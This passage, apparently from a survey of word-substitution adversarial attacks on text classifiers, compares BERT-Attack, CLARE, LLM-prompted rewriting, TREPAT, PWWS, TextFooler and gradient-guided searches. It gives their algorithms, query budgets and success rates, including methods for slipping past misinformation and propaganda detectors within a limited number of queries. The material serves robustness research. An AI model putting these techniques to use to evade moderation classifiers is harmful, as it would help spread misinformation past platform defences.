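BERT's vocabulary contains whole words and pieces of words, from which it builds rarer words. Replacing a single piece usually does not produce a word, so BERT-Attack replaces all the pieces together. For example, if the vocabulary splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", and BERT proposes K = 50 candidates for each piece, there are 50³, or 125,000, possible combinations. The attack joins each combination into a word, uses BERT to compute its perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model), and keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity. When Li, Ma and colleagues skipped words with several pieces, BERT's accuracy under attack on Yelp reviews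 rose from 5.1% to 7.1%, so handling these words makes the attack somewhat stronger.

BERT-Attack removes stop words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms from its candidate replacements. It has no part-of-speech filter and doesn't run a sentence encoder during the search, though Li, Ma and colleagues set a similarity threshold to exclude altered texts that differ too much from the originals. Attacking an IMDB review took 16 seconds on average, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

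On most tasks, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy more than TextFooler did and changed fewer words. On full-length Yelp reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1%, while TextFooler cut it to 6.6%. BERT-Attack changed 4.1% of the words and used 273 queries per review, while TextFooler changed 12.8% and used 743. On fake-news articles, which average 885 words, BERT-Attack cut accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5% by changing 1.1% of the words.

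The exception was SNLI hypotheses, which average eight words. TextFooler lowered accuracy on them to 4.0%, and BERT-Attack only to 7.4%. On the longer premises BERT-Attack was again stronger, lowering accuracy to 16.1%, compared with 20.8% for TextFooler. Li, Ma and colleagues believe that very short sentences give the language model too little context, and they suggest adding synonym lists for them.

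Leaving the original word in place while the model proposes replacements does not fully preserve the meaning. Three judges labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. The accuracy of their majority label fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB and from 90% to 70% on MNLI, an entailment dataset that covers several genres. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the larger drop to words that the premise and hypothesis share, since changing one of these makes the pair hard to judge. They also acknowledge that some candidates are antonyms or unrelated words. The antonym filter applies only to sentiment tasks, which may also contribute to the larger drop on MNLI.

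They also found that a larger K raises the success rate and lowers the encoder similarity by less than 2%, and concluded that the extra candidates were reasonable. Human ratings of BAE cast doubt on this conclusion, because the encoder gave higher similarity scores to texts that people rated worse.

### CLARE adds merging

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, which goes back to using blanks. It can replace a word, insert one after any position, or merge two adjacent words by putting a single blank in place of both. In a news item about the government's "cybersecurity chief", CLARE can fill that single blank with "consultant", "administrator" or "chief". Choosing "chief" simply deletes "cybersecurity". CLARE merges only noun phrases, because this keeps the text more grammatical.

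Li, Zhang and colleagues contrast this with BAE, which they say inserts words only next to a replaced word. That is true of BAE-R+I, but BAE-I inserts words without replacing any.

CLARE doesn't take a fixed number of candidates. It accepts every word z that satisfies two conditions:

> p(z | text with the blank) > k
>
> similarity(original text, altered text) > ℓ

CLARE lists few candidates for a blank with one obvious filling and more for a blank that many words fit. At each position, it finds the edit that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then applies these edits, starting with the strongest, until the label changes or it reaches a limit. BAE and BERT-Attack choose which words to change before generating candidates, whereas CLARE's order also depends on the new words. When limited to replacing words, CLARE succeeded on 66.7% of texts from AG News, a set of news items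 on four topics, compared with 63.4% for BERT-Attack.

The table shows the full comparison against BERT, on 1,000 texts of up to 100 words from each dataset. The second row is TextFooler with an added language-model filter that rejects words that don't fit the context. The last three columns are for AG News, where the original texts have a perplexity of 63.

| Attack | Success, Yelp | Success, AG News | Words changed | Grammar errors added per text | Perplexity |
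|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 56.1% | 23.3% | 1.43 | 331 |
| TextFooler with filter | 34.0% | 23.1% | 21.9% | 1.07 | 145 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 63.4% | 7.9% | 0.25 | 91 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.17 | 86 |

The filter removed more than half of TextFooler's successes, which suggests that many of them depended on words that didn't fit. BERT-Attack was weaker than TextFooler on Yelp in this study, but stronger in its own paper, which used different texts and settings.

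CLARE also depends on its filters. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the minimum probability k, the success rate on AG News rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled to 163 and encoder similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

They also tried filling the blanks with BERT instead of a small version of RoBERTa (a later model of the same kind). The success rate fell only slightly, from 79.1% to 78.4%, but CLARE had to change 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. Like Garg and Ramakrishnan, they suspect that BERT is less efficient at generating attacks on itself. RoBERTa may also be the better language model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

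Crowd workers compared CLARE with TextFooler on 300 AG News texts that both had attacked successfully. In 56% of responses they judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original, and in 16% they chose TextFooler's. For fluency and grammar, they preferred CLARE's version in 43% of responses and TextFooler's in 9%. However, they assigned the correct topic to 68% of CLARE's texts and 70% of TextFooler's. They did so for only 71% of the originals, because topics such as business and technology overlap, so this test could hardly have shown a difference.

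An insertion can change a sentence's meaning, as in one of CLARE's own examples. The premise describes a girl who snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". The hypothesis is that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work, and the correct label is neutral. CLARE inserted "unexpected" to make "nothing unexpected happened", and BERT's prediction switched to "contradiction". The new premise is fluent, but it leaves open whether the spell worked, so there is some justification for the changed prediction.

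Masked language models are still used to propose replacements. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares swaps guided by a masked language model with swaps guided by gradients, which tend to produce nonsensical text. The swaps guided by a masked language model were much more readable and still fooled the models under attack.

### Asking a large language model for synonyms

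An attacker can ask a large language model (LLM) for a word that both fits the sentence and means the same as the original, whereas filling in a blank only requires a word that fits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with ChatGLM-Pro in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*. They gave the model the sentence and the word, and asked for 15 synonyms that keep the sentence's meaning and grammar, ranked by how well they preserve the meaning.

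LLM-Attack still checks the replacement words that the LLM proposes. It changes at most 40% of the words, and it doesn't replace names or pronouns. Each replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word, a word vector close to the original's, and an encoder similarity of at least 0.9. The encoder check also catches badly formatted answers, such as lists to which the LLM has added other text.

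Wang and colleagues attacked BERT on 500 texts from each of three sentiment datasets. They ran TextFooler and BAE-R with the original settings and again with LLM-Attack's constraints. The table gives the success rates.

| Attack | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original settings | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, same constraints | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE-R, original settings | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
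| BAE-R, same constraints | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

The constraints lowered the success rates of TextFooler and BAE-R by 23 to 58 percentage points. Under the same constraints, the LLM was a better source of replacement words than BERT but a worse one than counter-fitted vectors. The limit on vector distance probably favours TextFooler, which already picks its candidates by that kind of distance.

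The LLM's main advantage was the quality of its adversarial texts. Two evaluators judged successful examples from LLM-Attack, TextFooler and BAE, all produced under the same constraints. They gave the correct label to 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's, compared with 90.2% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, 56.5% of TextFooler's and 39.1% of BAE's. The sample was probably small, because the seven percentages each fit a total of 92 judgements, which would mean two evaluators judged 46 texts per attack.

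The evaluators' standards are also questionable. In a review containing the phrase "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting", LLM-Attack changed "rewarded" to "advantaged". BAE, run with its original settings because it failed under the constraints, changed "fine" to "bad". Both evaluators chose LLM-Attack's version as the best, although few English speakers would write "advantaged" there.

### Asking for the whole altered text

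An LLM can also choose the words to change. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a sentence and its correct label, and asked for a new sentence with the same meaning that would receive a different label. Each version of the prompt also specified a kind of edit, such as replacing at most two words with synonyms, deleting at most two unimportant words, or adding at most two neutral words.

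A filter rejected any output that changed more than 15% of the words or scored below a minimum on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. GPT-3.5 was also the victim model.

Requests for synonyms succeeded on only 3.2% of inputs on average, or 6.8% when the prompt included five worked examples. With examples, requests for deletions succeeded on 8.4% of inputs and requests for additions on 13.4%. These rates are low partly because the method does not search through alternatives. GPT-3.5 generates one sentence per prompt without feedback on how the victim model scores it, whereas BAE can test dozens of candidates for every word.

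Later work also uses LLMs to write the adversarial text, but in different set-ups. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has several LLMs collaborate on texts that keep their meaning but mislead another LLM, and *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) uses agents to rewrite text.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, an attack that combines LLM rewriting with a search. TREPAT targets classifiers that detect propaganda, false claims, rumours and heavily partisan news. It is limited to 50 queries per text, because a social media platform would probably block a user who submitted thousands of posts.

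TREPAT splits the text into fragments and has an LLM rephrase each one. It then compares each new version with the original and separates the differences into small changes. For example, if the LLM rephrases "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease", there are three changes: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". Word-by-word attacks would miss the first two, which replace whole phrases.

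TREPAT's search combines these changes and always keeps the five versions that lower the correct label's probability the most. It discards changes that only add or delete words, and those that affect more than a third of the text. If the search runs out of changes, the LLM rephrases the best version so far.

LLM size mattered little in experiments by Przybyła and colleagues. They tried six open models with one to nine billion parameters, and the smallest had the best overall score on two of the four tasks. The most effective prompts were instructions to change the text's style, making news and encyclopaedia text more informal and Twitter threads more formal.

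With 50 queries, TREPAT changed a BERT classifier's answer on 38.7% of propaganda sentences, compared with 34.6% for BERT-Attack. On partisan news articles, which average 709 words, TREPAT succeeded on 18.5% and BERT-Attack on none. BERT-Attack needs one query per word to rank the words, so it used all 50 queries before replacing any. When Przybyła and colleagues submitted the LLM's rephrasings without splitting them into changes, success rates rose to 56.3% on the propaganda sentences and 30.0% on the news articles, but the automatic score for similarity in meaning fell from 0.71 to 0.54 on the propaganda sentences.

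Two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts without knowing which attack had produced each text. Each pair contained one text from TREPAT and one from the best older attack for that task and victim model. When they had a preference, the linguists chose TREPAT's text as closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They chose it as more natural in 40% of cases on fact-checking and up to 59% on partisan news. They agreed on 75% of the clear choices about meaning and 63% of those about naturalness. This is fairly good evidence that TREPAT preserves meaning better, but the two kinds of attack were about even on naturalness.

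BERT-Attack and TREPAT also made different kinds of errors. BERT-Attack changed the newspaper name "Guardian" to "forward", which made the sentence ungrammatical and removed a fact. TREPAT made fewer grammatical mistakes but tended to repeat itself, as in "their sincerely-held belief beliefs". Its LLMs also replaced crude or toxic wording with euphemisms that didn't fit the style of the text. TREPAT's filters removed most of these euphemisms, but crude or toxic wording is common in the texts that misinformation classifiers assess, so avoiding it left the attack with fewer usable changes.

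## Greedy search guided by the model's scores

Most score-based attacks choose among the candidate words by greedy search. At each step, the search makes the swap that most lowers the correct label's probability, and it never undoes a swap. The most thorough version tries every possible swap at every step. Another version needs fewer model queries because it ranks the words once and then changes them in that order.

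### Trying every swap

The greedy search in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) tries every permitted single swap in the current text at each step. It queries the classifier with each resulting text and keeps the one with the highest probability of the wrong label. It stops when that probability reaches 0.7 or when it has changed half of the words.

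In the toy case from the first section, an attacker with a budget of two swaps would proceed as follows:

1. The search tries Q (0.70), P (0.88) and F (0.75), and keeps Q.
2. It adds P to Q (0.65), then F to Q (0.55), and keeps F.

The budget is now used up and the label is still "positive", at 0.55. P and F together would have flipped it, at 0.45, but the search had already chosen Q. P lowers the score by only 0.02 on its own, but by 0.30 once F is in place. The known guarantee for greedy search doesn't cover swaps that reinforce each other. With a budget of three, the search would add P and flip the label at 0.40, changing one more word than necessary.

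Beam search lowers this risk by keeping several texts after each step instead of one. If it keeps two, both Q and F remain after the first step, and adding P to F gives the solution. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the 2018 attack as a beam search.

The 2018 attack took the 15 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each word as candidate replacements. It limited how far the average of the text's word vectors could move, and required the altered text's probability under a language model to stay within a factor of about 7.4 of the original's. Kuleshov and colleagues dropped the language-model rule for spam because many spam messages were already malformed. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the attack. Naive Bayes is a simple linear classifier that ignores word order, and a CNN is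 a convolutional neural network.

| Dataset | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word-level CNN | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mails | 97.1 → 15.1 | 99.1 → 39.8 | 99.7 → 64.5 | not tested |
| Yelp reviews | 87.9 → 9.0 | 95.3 → 24.0 | 94.9 → 39.0 | 95.1 → 53.0 |
| Fake news | 91.0 → 9.0 | 93.0 → 37.0 | 96.0 → 71.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |

The attack typically replaced 10% to 30% of the words. When the program picked swaps at random instead, accuracy never fell by more than seven points, so the damage came from using the model's scores to choose swaps.

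The figures for Naive Bayes are doubtful. In the 2021 paper, its accuracy under attack is 44.5% on Yelp and 51.0% on fake news, instead of 9.0% on both. So it is unclear whether linear classifiers are easier to fool than neural networks, and the 2018 paper contradicts itself on this point.

Kuleshov and colleagues attribute the attack's success to chance correlations. Vocabularies are so large that, in any finite training set, some words occur more often under one label by chance. A classifier learns these correlations, and the search finds synonyms that exploit them. For example, an LSTM classified a loan offer as spam with certainty. After the attack changed words such as "application" to "petition" and "accepted" to "recognized", the LSTM rated the message 89% likely to be legitimate.

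Some of the attack's successes are not real adversarial examples. In a review of a Thai restaurant, it changed "second worst" to "second largest", which removes part of the complaint that the classifier was supposed to detect.

### Ranking the words first

Suppose a text has n words with k candidates each, and the attack changes m words, once each. The thorough search makes nk queries for the first change, (n − 1)k for the second, and so on. If m grows in proportion to n, the total number of queries grows with the square of the text's length.

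A ranked search first estimates the importance of every word, using one query per word. It then visits the words in order of importance and tries only the candidates for the current word. The table shows the query counts for the earlier example of 100 words, five candidates per word and twenty changes, excluding the single query for the original text and assuming that the search changes every word it visits.

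| Search | Queries for m changes | n = 100, k = 5, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every swap at every step | k × (mn − m(m − 1)/2) | 9,050 |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | n + mk | 200 |
| PWWS | n + nk + m | 620 |

The drawback of this saving is that the order depends only on the original text, so a word that becomes important only after another swap, like "film" in the toy case, stays near the bottom of the list.

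### PWWS

PWWS stands for "probability weighted word saliency". Ren and colleagues define the saliency of a word as the fall in the correct label's probability when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. Saliency measures how much the model relies on the word, but not whether any synonym would do damage. PWWS therefore also tries all of the word's candidates in the original text and records the largest fall that any of them causes. With y as the correct label, the calculation is:

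> Sᵢ = p(y | x) − p(y | x with xᵢ blanked out)
>
> ΔPᵢ = p(y | x) − p(y | x with xᵢ replaced by its best substitute)
>
> Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / (exp(S₁) + … + exp(Sₙ))

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. PWWS sorts the words by H and inserts the chosen substitutes in that order until the label changes. It doesn't limit the number of changes or reconsider a substitute after earlier swaps.

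In the toy sentence, suppose that blanking out "charming" lowers the score by 0.30, "great" by 0.25, "acting" by 0.05, "film" by 0.01, and the other two words by nothing. The weights are then 0.202 for "charming", 0.192 for "great" and 0.151 for "film". Multiplying these by the effects of the swaps (0.20, 0.15 and 0.02) gives H values of 0.040, 0.029 and 0.003. PWWS would therefore apply Q, then F, then P, making the same mistake as the thorough search.

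The weights in this example are close together, as they are in general. Saliencies within one text differ by at most 1, so no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another. The effect of the best substitute can vary far more, so it usually determines the order.

Ren and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. They compared PWWS with searches that used the same kind of synonyms but went through the words from left to right or in order of saliency alone. Each cell gives accuracy under attack, followed by the share of words replaced.

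| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Left to right | By saliency | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-level CNN | 86.6% | 10.0%; 15.1% | 9.6%; 14.4% | 5.5%; 3.8% |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 84.9% | 3.6%; 4.3% | 3.9%; 4.7% | 2.0%; 3.4% |
| AG News, character-level CNN | 89.7% | 58.5%; 26.5% | 62.5%; 21.9% | 56.3%; 18.9% |
| AG News, word-level CNN | 90.6% | 60.7%; 20.3% | 59.7%; 20.2% | 56.7%; 16.8% |
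| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.0% | 62.5%; 37.1% | 62.5%; 39.8% | 53.0%; 35.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-level CNN | 96.0% | 69.2%; 30.1% | 66.7%; 30.4% | 57.7%; 25.4% |

Ordering words by saliency alone was hardly better than reading order, and on two of the six models it was worse. PWWS was the strongest attack on all six. Ren and colleagues did not test an order based only on the substitute's effect, so the experiment cannot show how much adding saliency improves that order.

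PWWS was much weaker on AG News (four labels) and Yahoo! Answers (ten labels) than on IMDB (two labels). The paper gives no query counts.

An attack can also change a text substantially while replacing few words. In one negative film review, PWWS replaced only one word, while an attack that picked random synonyms replaced about 20. But PWWS changed the reviewer's rating from "1/10" to "7/10", which altered the most explicit evidence of the reviewer's opinion. A reader would probably still call the review negative, because the rest of it advises people not to watch the film.

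### TextFooler

In TextFooler, Jin and colleagues rank words by deletion, as BAE does. If deleting a word changes the label to y′, however, their formula adds the rise in the probability of y′ to the fall in the correct label's:

> Iᵢ = [p(y | x) − p(y | x without xᵢ)] + [p(y′ | x without xᵢ) − p(y′ | x)]

For example, if deleting a word lowers "positive" from 0.90 to 0.40, "negative" rises from 0.10 to 0.60, and the word scores 1.00 instead of 0.50. Words whose deletion flips the label therefore rank higher.

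TextFooler removes stop words only after this ranking, so it queries the model about words it will never change. It then goes down the list as BAE does and keeps the most damaging candidate for each word, but its candidates are counter-fitted neighbours that have passed its filters. If no candidate lowers the correct label's probability, it leaves the word unchanged. The attack stops when a candidate changes the predicted label or no words are left to try. Unlike PWWS, it takes earlier swaps into account when choosing each substitute, but it doesn't update the ranking.

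Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The cells show, in order, the percentage accuracy before and after the attack, the perturbation rate, and the average number of queries.

| Dataset (average words) | Word-level CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20) | 78.0 → 2.8; 14.3%; 123 | 80.7 → 3.1; 14.9%; 126 | 86.0 → 11.5; 16.7%; 166 |
| AG News (43) | 91.5 → 1.5; 15.2%; 228 | 91.3 → 3.8; 18.6%; 273 | 94.2 → 12.5; 22.0%; 357 |
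| Yelp (152) | 93.8 → 1.1; 8.3%; 487 | 96.0 → 2.1; 10.6%; 629 | 97.0 → 6.6; 13.9%; 827 |
| IMDB (215) | 89.2 → 0.0; 3.5%; 524 | 89.8 → 0.3; 5.1%; 666 | 90.9 → 13.6; 6.1%; 1,134 |
| Fake news (885) | 96.7 → 15.9; 11.0%; 3,367 | 94.0 → 16.4; 10.1%; 3,343 | 97.8 → 19.3; 11.7%; 4,403 |

BERT was harder to fool than the two older models on every dataset, but its accuracy still fell below 20%. The attack made roughly two to eight queries per word, which supports the claim that the number of queries grows linearly with text length. The fake-news detectors resisted the attack best because it easily made real articles look fake but had much more trouble making fake articles look real.

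TextFooler cut a CNN's accuracy on AG News to 1.5%, while PWWS cut it only to 56.7%. TextFooler's longer candidate lists are a likely reason, though each paper trained its own models.

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues had TextFooler change words in random order while holding the perturbation rate fixed. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News. The ranking is therefore essential when the number of changes is fixed. A later comparison found that it matters less when the search can continue through the whole text.

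### The searches on equal terms

Jin and colleagues reported a success rate of 97.8% against an LSTM on Yelp, compared with 74.8% for the 2018 attack by Kuleshov and colleagues. But the two attacks differed in their candidates and filters as well as their search. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran different searches with the same candidates and constraints. The table gives success rates and average queries per successful attack for BERT on Yelp. All the similarity thresholds were 0.9, which helps explain why success rates with counter-fitted vectors are so much lower than TextFooler's.

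| Search | Counter-fitted vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 42.7%; 5,546 | 95.6%; 19,810 | 67.3%; 9,674 |
| Every swap at every step | 39.5%; 810 | 93.2%; 3,668 | 63.2%; 1,480 |
| PWWS order | 35.3%; 259 | 95.1%; 1,300 | 58.2%; 395 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7%; 189 | 91.9%; 364 | 54.3%; 238 |
| Ranking by blanking out | 33.2%; 187 | 92.3%; 344 | 55.3%; 232 |
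| Random order | 29.9%; 61 | 72.3%; 279 | 53.9%; 118 |

Ranking words by deleting them or by blanking them out gives nearly the same results. With WordNet's candidates, both are barely better than a random order, which requires no ranking step. Unlike in Jin and colleagues' experiment, a random search here could continue until it had tried every word. A good ranking mainly lets the attack succeed with fewer changes, and it raises the final success rate by a large margin only with HowNet's candidates.

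The thorough search succeeded more often than deletion ranking and changed fewer words. With counter-fitted vectors, it changed 3.4% of the words in a Yelp review, while deletion ranking changed 6.9%. The extra queries it needs matter little for short texts. On MR with HowNet candidates, it succeeded on 78.6% of reviews with 214 queries, while deletion ranking succeeded on 53.6% with 59 queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked searches for longer ones.

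PWWS made more queries than the thorough search in 8 of 15 experiments, and its success rate was 2.5 percentage points lower on average, which raises doubts about whether it is worth using. It can make more queries because it tries every candidate for every word before it changes anything. For a text of n words with k candidates each, it has already made more than nk queries when it applies its first swap, while the thorough search needs only nk queries if one swap is enough. On long reviews, which take several swaps, PWWS makes far fewer queries.

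Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, judged PWWS more effective than Kuleshov's greedy search and used it to generate training examples. Yoo and colleagues compared the methods in more settings and found PWWS less effective in most of them, although it beat the thorough search with HowNet on Yelp.

### Ways to save queries

Even a ranked search may use too many queries for an attacker who pays for each one or wants to avoid notice. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimate that 1,000 queries to a commercial cloud classifier cost about $0.50 to $1. They point out that attacks discard the results of failed queries, and they reuse these results in two ways.

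The first method replaces the deletion ranking. Li and Yang train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on all the queries from earlier attacks to predict which altered texts fool the model. Its coefficients show which words tend to appear in successful attacks, and the next attack changes those words first. The first text attacked still needs the deletion ranking because there are no earlier queries to learn from, so the method suits an attacker with many texts.

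The second shortens the candidate lists. Each swap moves a word in some direction in the space of counter-fitted vectors, and Li and Yang record the direction of the swap that has lowered the correct label's probability most. For the next word, they take about 100 neighbours but query the model only on the 30 or so whose directions are closest to the recorded one.

They claim that the method needs 3 to 30 times fewer queries. The larger figure comes from genetic search, a much more expensive method whose settings they also changed. The savings for TextFooler's greedy search against BERT were smaller:

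| Dataset | Queries | Accuracy under attack | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1,134 → 404 | 13.6% → 13.4% | 6.1% → 6.1% |
| Yelp | 827 → 471 | 6.6% → 2.7% | 13.9% → 13.7% |
| AG News | 357 → 188 | 12.5% → 12.2% | 22.0% → 26.6% |

The number of queries fell by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 with no loss of attack strength, though the attack changed more words on AG News. On IMDB, the learned ranking alone cut the queries to 430, and the shorter candidate lists alone cut them to 829. Skipping the deletion step saves only about 215 queries on a review of average length, so most of the ranking's benefit must have another source. Changing fewer words doesn't explain it, because the perturbation rate rose to 8.7% with the new ranking alone. Li and Yang do not explain the rest of the saving.

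Other methods also learn which words to attack. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information*, start from a word ranking learned without querying the victim word by word, and find that a few extra queries improve it. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) scores words with an attention model, a network trained to weight the words of a text. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, record past queries and use statistical tests to decide when a new one is unnecessary.

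The search method in Ghosh and Rusert's *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) needs no training. It queries the model with the first half of the text removed, then with only the second half removed. It repeats this within the half whose removal lowered the probability more, until one word is left. Each split takes two queries, so finding a word in a 256-word text takes 16 queries instead of 256. The method stores the scores of all pieces and reuses them to find the next word.

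In a test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, BinarySelect took an average of 17 queries to find its first word and 57 to find its first ten, while deletion took 231. The difference was small on the shorter AG News texts, where BinarySelect took 36 queries to find ten words and deletion took 40. If an attack has to rank every word, BinarySelect needs nearly twice as many queries as deletion.

BinarySelect also often misses the most important word. The word ranked highest by deleting each word in turn was absent from BinarySelect's first ten in 255 of 1,000 AG News texts and 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews. One possible reason is that half of a text can contain words that push the prediction in opposite directions, so removing them all has little effect. These misses weaken the attack less than their frequency suggests, because replacing other words can also flip the label. On Yelp, with WordNet synonyms as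 replacements, BinarySelect used 32% fewer queries and made the attack about five percentage points less effective.

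## Search guided by gradients, and when greedy search is near-optimal

A white-box attacker can estimate the effect of every possible word swap without querying the model about each one. A single backward pass gives the gradient at every word of the text, and the attacker can calculate the estimates from these gradients with little extra computation. The estimates are rough, so later attacks use gradients more cautiously.

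### Estimating a swap from one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked out the estimate for characters and then applied it to words. Let **a** be the vector of the current word, **b** the vector of a possible replacement, and **g** the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the vector at that position. The loss rises as the probability of the correct label falls. Then:

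> estimated rise in loss = **g** · (**b** − **a**)

The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. It is large when the move from the old word to the new one points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Because **g** is the same for every replacement at a position, the attacker needs only one forward and one backward pass to rank the whole vocabulary at every position.

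The same arithmetic works for a probability instead of a loss. In the toy sentence, suppose word vectors have two coordinates, with "great" at (0.8, 0.1) and "fine" at (0.6, 0.3). Suppose also that the gradient of the probability of "negative" at "great" is (−0.5, 0.2). Swapping in "fine" moves the vector by (−0.2, 0.2), so the estimated rise in probability is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14, compared with a true rise of 0.15.

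To change several words, HotFlip runs a beam search that ranks swaps by their gradient estimates and recomputes the gradient after each change. A search that keeps 10 texts at each step and makes 20 changes takes about 200 forward passes and 200 backward passes. For a 100-word text and a vocabulary of 10,000, the same search would take about 200 million queries if the attacker queried the model about every swap instead.

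When HotFlip changed characters, it fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9. When it changed words, it produced just 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the sentences that a sentiment CNN had classified correctly. This is probably because the constraints were strict. A replacement needed the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and the attack could not change stop words or swap one form of a word for another. Some of the 41 are convincing. For example, a sentence that calls "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film is still an insult after HotFlip changes "good" to "terrific", but the CNN changed its answer.

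*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) had already used a cruder method. For each of the 128 coordinates of a word's vector, the attack computes whether the coordinate should go up or down to weaken the predicted label. It then searches a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose vector differs from the current word's in the directions that best match these.

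The attack made an LSTM misclassify all 2,000 reviews in its training set, changing an average of 9 words out of 71. But the LSTM had probably memorised much of that set, since its accuracy was 100% on the training reviews and only 78% on new ones. The method also did not require the new word to resemble the old one. For example, it changed "I wouldn't rent this one" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which a reader can still recognise as negative but which isn't normal English.

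### Why the estimate fails for distant words

The formula is a linear approximation of the model near the current text. Lei and colleagues point out that its error grows with the square of the distance between the old and new vectors. Suppose that the word "solid" lies at (−0.9, 0.6) in the toy example. Replacing "great" with "solid" moves the vector by (−1.7, 0.5), so the estimated probability of "negative" rises by 0.95, from 0.10 to an impossible 1.05.

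An attack that relied on the estimate would still choose "solid" over "fine". Longer moves tend to produce larger dot products, so ranking words by the estimate favours those for which the estimate is least reliable. Limiting the distance helps, but synonyms can be far apart even in good word vectors. Common neural network components such as the ReLU make the problem worse. The ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so its slope changes abruptly at zero.

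The estimate also ignores how swaps affect each other. If the model were linear, each swap would contribute a fixed amount, and the attacker could pick the best word at each position, then change the m positions with the largest contributions. Lei and colleagues prove that this simplified problem is easy to solve. But even with exact contributions for each swap, the attacker would choose Q and F instead of P and F in the toy case, the same mistake greedy search makes. HotFlip partly avoids this by recomputing the gradient after each change.

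### Moving all the word vectors at once

Tsai and colleagues use gradients in their "Global Search" to shift all the word vectors of a review together, and look for real words afterwards. Let E be the original vectors, δ the shift, and f the classifier's output between 0 and 1. The paper gives this objective:

> J(δ) = (f(E) − f(E + δ))² + λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂‖E − (E + δ)‖

The first term measures how far the output has moved, and the other two are meant to keep the shift small. Those two terms are the same penalty, because E − (E + δ) = −δ. The printed algorithm also starts at δ = 0, where J is at its minimum, and takes steps that lower J, so δ would never change. Tsai and colleagues must have run a different version.

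After each step, the method records the real word nearest to each shifted vector. Once the shifted vectors flip the label, it goes through the positions from the largest shift to the smallest, substituting the most recently recorded word that is within a distance limit. It stops when the resulting text also flips the label or when it has changed too many words.

Tsai and colleagues compared Global Search with their "Greedy Search" and with a misspelling baseline that swapped two letters in half of the words, skipping words of three letters or fewer. The target was a CNN with 90% accuracy on IMDB reviews, and they tested each method on 500 reviews that the CNN had classified correctly. Fifteen volunteers judged the sentiment of altered reviews and rated their similarity to the originals from 1 to 5.

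| Method | Success rate | Volunteers' accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 6% | 70% | 3.8 |
| Greedy Search | 65% | 30% | 2.9 |
| Global Search | 72% | 83% | 4.4 |

The volunteers saw versions of only two reviews, so their judgements are weak evidence about the methods in general. In the published example, Global Search changed "bad acting" to "worse acting" and an exclamation mark to "yes". Greedy Search changed "go into this movie" in the opening to "leave into this blockbuster".

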